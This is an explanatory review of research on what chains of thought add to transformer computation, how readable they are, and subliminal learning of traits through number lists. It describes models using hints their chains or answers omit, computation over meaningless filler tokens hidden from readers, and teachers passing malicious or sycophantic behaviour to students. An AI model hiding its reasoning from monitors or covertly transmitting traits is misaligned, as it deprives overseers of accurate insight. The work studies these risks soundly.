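To study what a chain adds to the computation, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. These circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster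 than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known results. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognize only languages in TC⁰, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. With fixed precision, it can recognize only languages in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps can each depend on the one before.

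Suppose a prompt lists shuffles of five cards and asks for the final order. One method is to combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 6 rounds for 64 shuffles and 10 for about 1,000. The number of rounds grows with the list, but a model's number of layers is fixed. Most complexity theorists believe that fixed-depth circuits of the TC⁰ kind can't solve this problem at every length, though nobody has proved it.

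With a chain, the model can write down the order of the cards after each shuffle and use it to work out the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a fixed-depth transformer with T chain tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also proved that very short chains don't help. A transformer with fixed precision stays within AC⁰ if the number of chain tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length.

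Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers whose chains of thought grow polynomially with the length of the input can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof, the chain simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each chain token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and whether it moved left or right. To find the next symbol to read, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to get the current tape position, then finds the most recent step at that position and copies the symbol written there.

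Each of these tokens needs only a few bits. The card example has 120 possible orders, so a token that names one carries 6.9 bits. A narrow channel therefore doesn't prevent the model from computing an answer, as long as the chain is long enough for the problem. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) gives a result of this kind for questions made up of smaller questions, such as which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. A chain of about n tokens is enough for a question with n parts. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, a chain whose length grows as the logarithm of n is not enough.

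The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly modified transformer and numbers whose precision grows with the text. The limits concern ever longer inputs, so they may have little bearing on a prompt of ordinary length. Chen, Peng and Wu proved one such limit in 2024. Kurtulush calculated that it would start to constrain a model with 7 billion parameters only when the number of tokens in the prompt had more than 10³⁴ digits.

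### The number of steps between two tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a more practical measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the longest run of basic operations that a model can do one after another without passing through something a person can read. For a standard language model they treat every token as readable, so the count covers the computation of one token.

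They illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply an activation function. The second takes 4, because it also adds four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. The output takes 3, because it multiplies and adds but applies no activation function. The total is 9.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These figures are for the longest texts the models accept, but doubling the length adds only 20 steps to the largest model's count, because attention can add up numbers from many positions in parallel.

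Over a chain of 10,000 tokens, the largest model could do up to about 117 million steps in sequence, but a reader can see a new token after every 11,662 steps. If the model passed forward its final hidden state instead of a token, and nobody could interpret those vectors, all 117 million steps would happen with no readable text in between.

The figures are upper limits, since a more efficient circuit might do the same computation in fewer steps. The method also depends on a judgment about what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing readability by asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens alone. They acknowledge that even a readable token is only a snapshot of part of the computation and may be far from an explanation.

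### Repeating the layers instead of writing

Passing vectors from step to step has an advantage for some problems. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares chains of thought with models that apply the same layers several times, feeding all their hidden states back in without writing tokens.

The looped model's advantage comes from working in parallel. Its hidden states can hold many intermediate results at once, so in the card problem with 64 shuffles, it can combine all the neighboring pairs in one loop. It needs 6 loops in total. A chain of thought writes one result at a time, so its length depends on the total number of combinations.

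Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four problems. One was a 64-item version of the shuffle problem. The others were to determine whether two points in a network are connected, evaluate an arithmetic expression, and count the edits needed to turn one string into another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problem | 4 loops | 8 loops | Chain of 32 steps | Chain of 64 steps |
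|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining shuffles | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Network connection | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edits between strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On the shuffle problem, the looped model's accuracy rose from 0.8 percent at 4 loops to 100 percent at 6, the number of rounds that pairing needs. Guessing among 120 card orders would give about 0.8 percent. The chain model made the same jump between 16 and 32 steps.

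On arithmetic, 4 loops did better than 64 chain steps. But on the network connection and edit tasks, the longest chain scored slightly higher than the looped model at 8 loops, so vectors mostly saved steps rather than solving problems that chains could not. A loop also takes more computation than a chain step because it recomputes the whole sequence, though Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time on parallel hardware.

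Chains have an advantage when randomness helps. Suppose the task is to estimate the number of ways to color a map so that no two neighbors share a color. A chain can sample random colorings and base its estimate on them, because each token involves a random draw. The looped models in Xu and Sato's analysis are deterministic until they write an output token.

Xu and Sato prove that chains of thought can handle some estimation problems that looped models can't, assuming that no deterministic method does as well as random sampling on them. When asked for random colorings, the chain model also spread its answers more evenly over the valid ones, while the looped model kept returning to a smaller set. Random sampling adds noise when the output is meant to report the model's state, but it helps on these tasks.

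### Tasks where a chain improves the answers

Kurtulush tested whether the limit on sequential steps matters at ordinary lengths. Three chat models each answered the same questions twice, once directly, with room for only a few dozen tokens on most tests, and once with the option to write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first. The tests were GSM8K (school math), MATH (competition math), MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science knowledge), and HumanEval (short computer programs), for which the direct condition allowed 256 tokens.

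| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, with chain | Change across the three models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 73.6% | +53.9 to +68.0 |
| MATH | 4.7% | 63.3% | +55.4 to +67.5 |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 71.3% | +2.4 to +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.2% | 85.5% | 0.0 to +3.3 |
| HumanEval | 51.8% | 61.0% | −28.7 to +23.2 |

The benefit also grew with the number of steps. Without a chain, the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, correctly answered 54.2 percent of one-step GSM8K problems but only 7.1 percent of those with seven or more steps. With a chain, it scored above 91 percent regardless of the number of steps. Only 14 problems have seven or more steps, but the same decline appears on MATH.

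Kurtulush had registered the predictions in advance, after seeing a few early results. One was that chains would make answers to knowledge questions worse, but they made almost no difference. The models may have seen those questions in training, which would leave little for a chain to improve. To check whether memorized answers explained the math results, Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the school problems, and the gains stayed between 59.8 and 65.4 points.

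The experiment can't separate the effect of writing things down from the effect of more computation, because a transformer gets more sequential computation only by writing more tokens. The gain on HumanEval also didn't depend only on the number of steps, since the chain badly hurt the smallest Qwen model and helped the largest.

### A chain that adds no information

Kurtulush ran the models at temperature zero, so they always took the most probable token, and the prompt and the weights determined every chain. For a reader who has the weights, the entropy H(C|P) of the chain C given the prompt P is zero. Once that reader knows P, the chain can't reduce their uncertainty about anything, including the correct answer A, so I(A;C|P) is zero too.

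Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH rose from 4.7 to 63.3 percent when it wrote long chains of thought. The model has the prompt and the weights, but its computation is limited, so it can't work out what they imply in a single pass. The chain increases the usable information about the answer without adding any Shannon information.

A person who has no time to do the calculation benefits in the same way. At higher temperatures, the chain also carries the bits of the random draw. But if the random seed counts as part of the input, as Levy and colleagues assume, the draw also adds zero bits for a reader who can rerun the model.

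### Computing over meaningless tokens

If a model can benefit from extra tokens regardless of their meaning, a chain of thought could give it more computation without describing any of that computation. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Dots* by inserting dots or counting sequences between a question and the place for the answer. The dots are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the problem.

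On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 answered 31 percent correctly without the filler and 61 percent with it. Kimi K2, another large open model, improved from 18 to 36 percent. On questions that require adding a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54 to 72 percent. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all.

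The extra positions give the model more hidden states. With filler, the position that produces the answer attends less to the question and more to the dots, whose hidden states already contain information from the question. To test whether these states affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues replaced the cache entries at the dots with those from a similar problem with a different answer. In the equation task, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th place in the ranking of next tokens, though the model gave that answer in only 6.4 percent of cases.

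They also recovered the intermediate results by applying the output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers and giving the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. That model named the intermediate values correctly in 82 to 94 percent of cases. Someone with access to the hidden states can therefore recover most of the working, even though the dots in the text show none of it.

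Filler doesn't replace a written chain, however. In DeepSeek V3, the calculation over dots looked like the model's ordinary one-pass work spread over more positions, with intermediate results appearing in the same order from layer to layer. In a written chain, each intermediate result appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. This is expected from the theorems, because dots add room for parallel work but don't pass results from the last layer back to the first.

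Other tests found smaller or no gains:

- *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports improvements of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, mostly in smaller models.
- *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler helped Qwen3-235B on a counting task and not on arithmetic. On multiplication, the best filler added 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colors dropped accuracy to near zero.
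- *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect of filler on newer frontier models across a range of benchmarks. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models modestly.

Computation over meaningless tokens does occur, but how much it helps depends on the model and the task. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks that split cleanly into intermediate values, which makes the values easier to decode than they would be in open-ended reasoning.

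### Hints that the chain leaves out

Even when a chain consists of readable sentences, they may not describe what led to the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that points to one option. When the hint makes the model switch to that option, they check whether the chain mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes cases in which a hint shifts the distribution of answers even though the chain never mentions it. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20 percent, though it was much higher in some settings.

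Newer tests compare the chain with the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its chains and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8 percent of its chains and 5.3 percent of its answers. So a chain can be a much fuller report than the answer that follows it.

These rates don't show that chains have become honest since the earlier tests. They come from a keyword search, which could also count a chain that mentions a hint only to dismiss it. The models and hints also differ.

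A longer chain of thought doesn't seem to make the final answer more likely to include what the chain says. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models with short chains acknowledged a hint in the chain but not in the answer about as often as models with long chains. The rate varied more with the type of hint, from 38.7 to 72.2 percent.

Lack of room can't explain these omissions. Whether a hint influenced the answer is at most 1 bit of information, and a model can write "I used the hint" in a few tokens of a chain that runs to thousands. In September 2026, OpenAI described the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the text what the model is doing. Monitorability can drop in this way without any change in how many bits the chain carries.

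Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...) to explain the difference between working and reporting. A program can compute each number from the ones before it, so it needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but those numbers don't show how it got 42. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone who took the numbers literally.

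Brown-Cohen and colleagues think current chains of thought are mostly readable because models learn to write by imitating human text. They think stronger training for correct answers could make the chains less readable. They cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models that needed a chain to solve a task struggled to keep the relevant reasoning out of it. A model has to use the text to carry out a calculation with many steps, so the intermediate results are likely to appear there. But a hint about a multiple-choice question can affect the answer within a single forward pass, so the model doesn't need to write it down.

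## Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Language models can leave traces in their text that no reader would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a language model can pass on a liking for owls to another model through lists of numbers. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). One copy of a model, the teacher, gets a system prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. The teacher then answers thousands of requests to continue a list of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune (further train) a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees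 the teacher's system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favorite animal.

According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, students of the owl-loving teacher chose owls more than 60 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 12 percent for students of a neutral teacher. Students of teachers that gave malicious answers became more likely to give them too, although the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

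The filter might have missed some hidden reference to owls, but Cloud said in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell the traits apart better than chance.

### Why the starting point matters

The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that, if both start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either toward the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

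Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. It outputs a + b on number prompts and b when asked about owls. The teacher is given a liking for owls by setting b to 1, so it outputs 1 on number prompts. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to output 1 on number prompts ends up with a = b = 0.5. It now has half the teacher's liking for owls, without any training on owls. If the student instead comes from a different base model, whose number output is a − b, learning to output 1 gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which lowers its liking for owls.

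Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image network with one output for each digit and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to recognize digits, then trained a student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then recognize digits well above chance. When Madl (2026) repeated this in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* with a teacher that had started from different random weights than the student, the student stayed at chance.

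### Token entanglement

The proof does not show what in the numbers carries the trait. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation. A model has too few dimensions to keep all its output vectors at right angles, so the scores of some tokens are linked. On this account, the prompt about owls raises the teacher's score for "owl" even while the teacher writes numbers, and this slightly raises the scores of certain numbers, such as 087. Those numbers then appear more often in the lists, and training the student to write them raises its score for "owl".

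To find an animal's entangled numbers, the researchers told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the animal, asked for its favorite animal, and noted which number tokens became more probable. Then, without any training, they told the model that it loved the number 23, which raised the probability of "cat" from 1 to 90 percent. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists.

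In the discussion under the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers*, one reader objected that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain a strong link between "owl" and 087. A rough calculation supports this. Llama 3's vocabulary has 1,110 number tokens. With random output vectors of equal length and d = 4,096, the number closest to "owl" would have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 with it. Moving the final hidden state along the "owl" vector until the score of "owl" rises by 10 would raise that number's score by 0.5 and its odds by about two thirds. Among 30,000 sampled numbers, it would appear about 50 times instead of 30. But a model writing numbers probably wouldn't raise the score of "owl" that much. A rise of 2 would add only about 3 appearances, which is less than the usual random variation.

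In the original study, shuffling the numbers across lists drastically reduced transmission of the trait, although each number still appeared as often as before. This result is harder to reconcile with entanglement, and it suggests that most of the effect depends on the order of the numbers.

Zur and colleagues also tried to block the effect by removing unlikely tokens. When the teacher could write only tokens with a probability above 5 percent, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60 to about 28 percent. They concluded that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

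### Whether the output layer carries the trait

Madl tested whether overlap between output vectors can transmit a preference. He trained a teacher to favor one token, such as "seven", and trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. He left "seven" out of the training, so the student could learn only from the other tokens. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5. The other tokens whose probabilities rose most were "eight", "nine" and "six", which have output vectors similar to that of "seven".

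He then removed the part of the output vector of "seven" that it shared with its neighbors. The probability fell below 0.001, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. He also gave the trained student 27 substitute vectors for the token, at varying distances from the neighbors. The closer a vector was to the neighbors, the more its score rose, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

This shows that one preference can be passed on through the geometry of the output layer, but it's weaker evidence that number lists pass on a preference for owls this way. In Madl's tests with "owl", the neighbors included "eagle" and other spellings of "owl", all of which a numbers-only filter would delete. When he used number lists, the preference was for a digit, and most of a digit's neighbors are other numbers. The probability of the digit rose from 0.00015 to only 0.017, and removing the overlap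 eliminated the rise. Madl doesn't claim that number lists pass on preferences mainly this way.

He found that more complex behavior was passed on differently. He trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, and its students acquired 63 percent of the effect even though he had left words such as "yes" and "no" out of the training. Leaving out the neighbors of those words barely changed this, whereas leaving out 100 neighbors of "seven" had nearly eliminated the preference for "seven". The habit of agreeing seemed to depend on the layers below the output matrix.

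Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested the link between animals and numbers in two sizes of Llama 3.1, using prompts and no training. For 18 animals and all 1,110 number tokens, he measured how well the similarity between an animal's and a number's output vectors predicted the effect of prompting with that number on the animal's probability. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Squaring these shows that the similarity of these fixed vectors explains only about 3.5 and 1.2 percent of the variation.

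He also replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the state from a run that used a different number, then checked which number the final animal scores followed. When he did this halfway through the layers, it had almost no effect in the smaller model, but the larger model's scores mostly followed the new number. The larger model therefore links the number to the animal well before the output matrix.

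The entanglement account also has a problem with models that split numbers into digits. Velmurugan tested two small Qwen3 models, which split 087 into three tokens. When he scored the whole number, the positive link disappeared. Averaging the scores per token seemed to restore it, but only because this mixed numbers of different lengths. Zur and colleagues had reported their results for an earlier Qwen model. Velmurugan's tests don't involve training, so they limit the entanglement account but don't show what happens in a student model.

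Nief and colleagues summarize another possible explanation from Schrodi and colleagues. At a few positions in the lists, the teacher with its animal prompt predicts a different token than an unprompted model would. Leaving those positions out of the student's training eliminated the effect.

### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model that takes less compute. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which limits its rank to a value r that the researcher chooses.

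Traits transferred best at intermediate values of r, the LoRA rank. A liking for cats transferred best at r = 8 and a liking for eagles at r = 64, while a liking for dolphins never transferred. For wolves, the share of answers naming the animal was 8.9 percent before training, 1.0 percent at r = 2, 50.4 percent at r = 32 and 10.3 percent at r = 512. Training all the weights without LoRA eliminated the effect.

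The trait also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9 percent when the prompt called it Qwen. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the LoRA corrections only at the word "Qwen". These students had learned a response to a particular piece of text more than a general liking for an animal.

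Hu and colleagues present evidence that the claim about LoRA is too strong. They trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table of input vectors, without LoRA. The effect became stronger and appeared even in Llama 3 models, which had hardly changed under the usual method. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt also strengthened it. The image network in the original study didn't use LoRA either. LoRA therefore isn't necessary, although the training settings strongly affect whether a student picks up the trait. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1, so the original result with that model can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

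Lists of numbers can pass on a trait even when they don't come from a model that has it. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used numbers from a random number generator. They calculated how much training on each number would push the model toward a chosen animal, such as elephants, then left out some of the numbers that pushed the other way. This changed the animal the model named as its favorite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Their note is preliminary, and they don't know why the method works.

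### Putting the trait into words

Hu and colleagues also tried to recover the teacher's system prompt from the lists. Since that prompt should predict the lists best, they searched for the text that made the numbers most probable.

SALVE replaces the system prompt with 128 vectors and, keeping the model's weights frozen, adjusts the vectors until the model predicts the lists well. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. The model's first attempts are often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers.

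SALVE recovered text naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on Qwen-2.5. One recovered text began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". When used as system prompts, the recovered texts made the model name the animal 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the original prompts. An earlier method that also has the model repeat its prompt found the animal in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other kinds of search never found it. SALVE also identified the trait from lists that had failed to change a student, including those for Llama 3, so the trait was in those lists even though the usual training had not picked it up.

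SALVE was less reliable when the researchers created the teacher's preference by changing its hidden states instead of its prompt. The recovered text can also contain details that the model made up.

### How much the numbers carry, and for whom

The losses in this experiment give a rough estimate of how much the lists reveal about the prompt. The average loss on the lists was 0.410 with the original prompts and 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt. If these are nats per token, the difference is about 0.15 bits. After 100 tokens, a reader who could run the model with both prompts would have about 15 bits of evidence for the original prompt, or odds of more than 30,000 to 1. Some of that evidence may come from changes that any prompt about loving an animal would cause, which wouldn't help identify the animal.

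A human reader learns nothing about the trait from the lists, and neither does the model when it simply reads them. The same model can recover the trait through SALVE's search, and a copy can acquire it through training. The numbers are the same in each case, but the amount of usable information differs. For the model, that amount depends on what it does with the numbers as well as on its weights.

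The channel is still narrow despite these results. Identifying one of 18 equally likely animals takes 4.2 bits, about a quarter of what one token can carry, and the teacher could have named the animal in a single word. Researchers usually train a student on about 10,000 lists to pass on one preference. The text can carry information about the model that wrote it without describing that model, so not all the bits in the text count as part of its meaning.

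### Teacher and student as speaker and listener

Subliminal learning seems to fit Ji and colleagues' view that more is lost in communication when speaker and listener are less alike, since the trait usually passes between copies of the same model and not between different models.

In Madl's tests, the preference for "seven" passed between separately trained models as strongly as between copies, because their output vectors had a similar arrangement. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and used one small model to select the 25,000 that best fit a prompt about flattery. Training on these pairs made all five models they tested more likely to give in to users' opinions, including four unrelated to the small one.

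The comparison with a speaker and a listener also fails because the student isn't told anything. A person who hears "I love owls" learns something about the speaker and usually keeps their own taste in animals, whereas the student starts to name owls as its own favorite without learning anything about the teacher. Ji and colleagues' listener has to represent the speaker's state, but training on the lists changes the student's weights without requiring it to represent the teacher's state. In Long and Paulo's experiment, there was no speaker whose state the numbers could have described.

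The closest parallel in Ji and colleagues' account is Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, because no description could make her brain respond to red as other people's do. Fine-tuning makes this kind of change, altering how the student responds without giving it a description. But it can change a student that has no trait in common with the source of the data, so a successful transfer doesn't show that the two now share a state.
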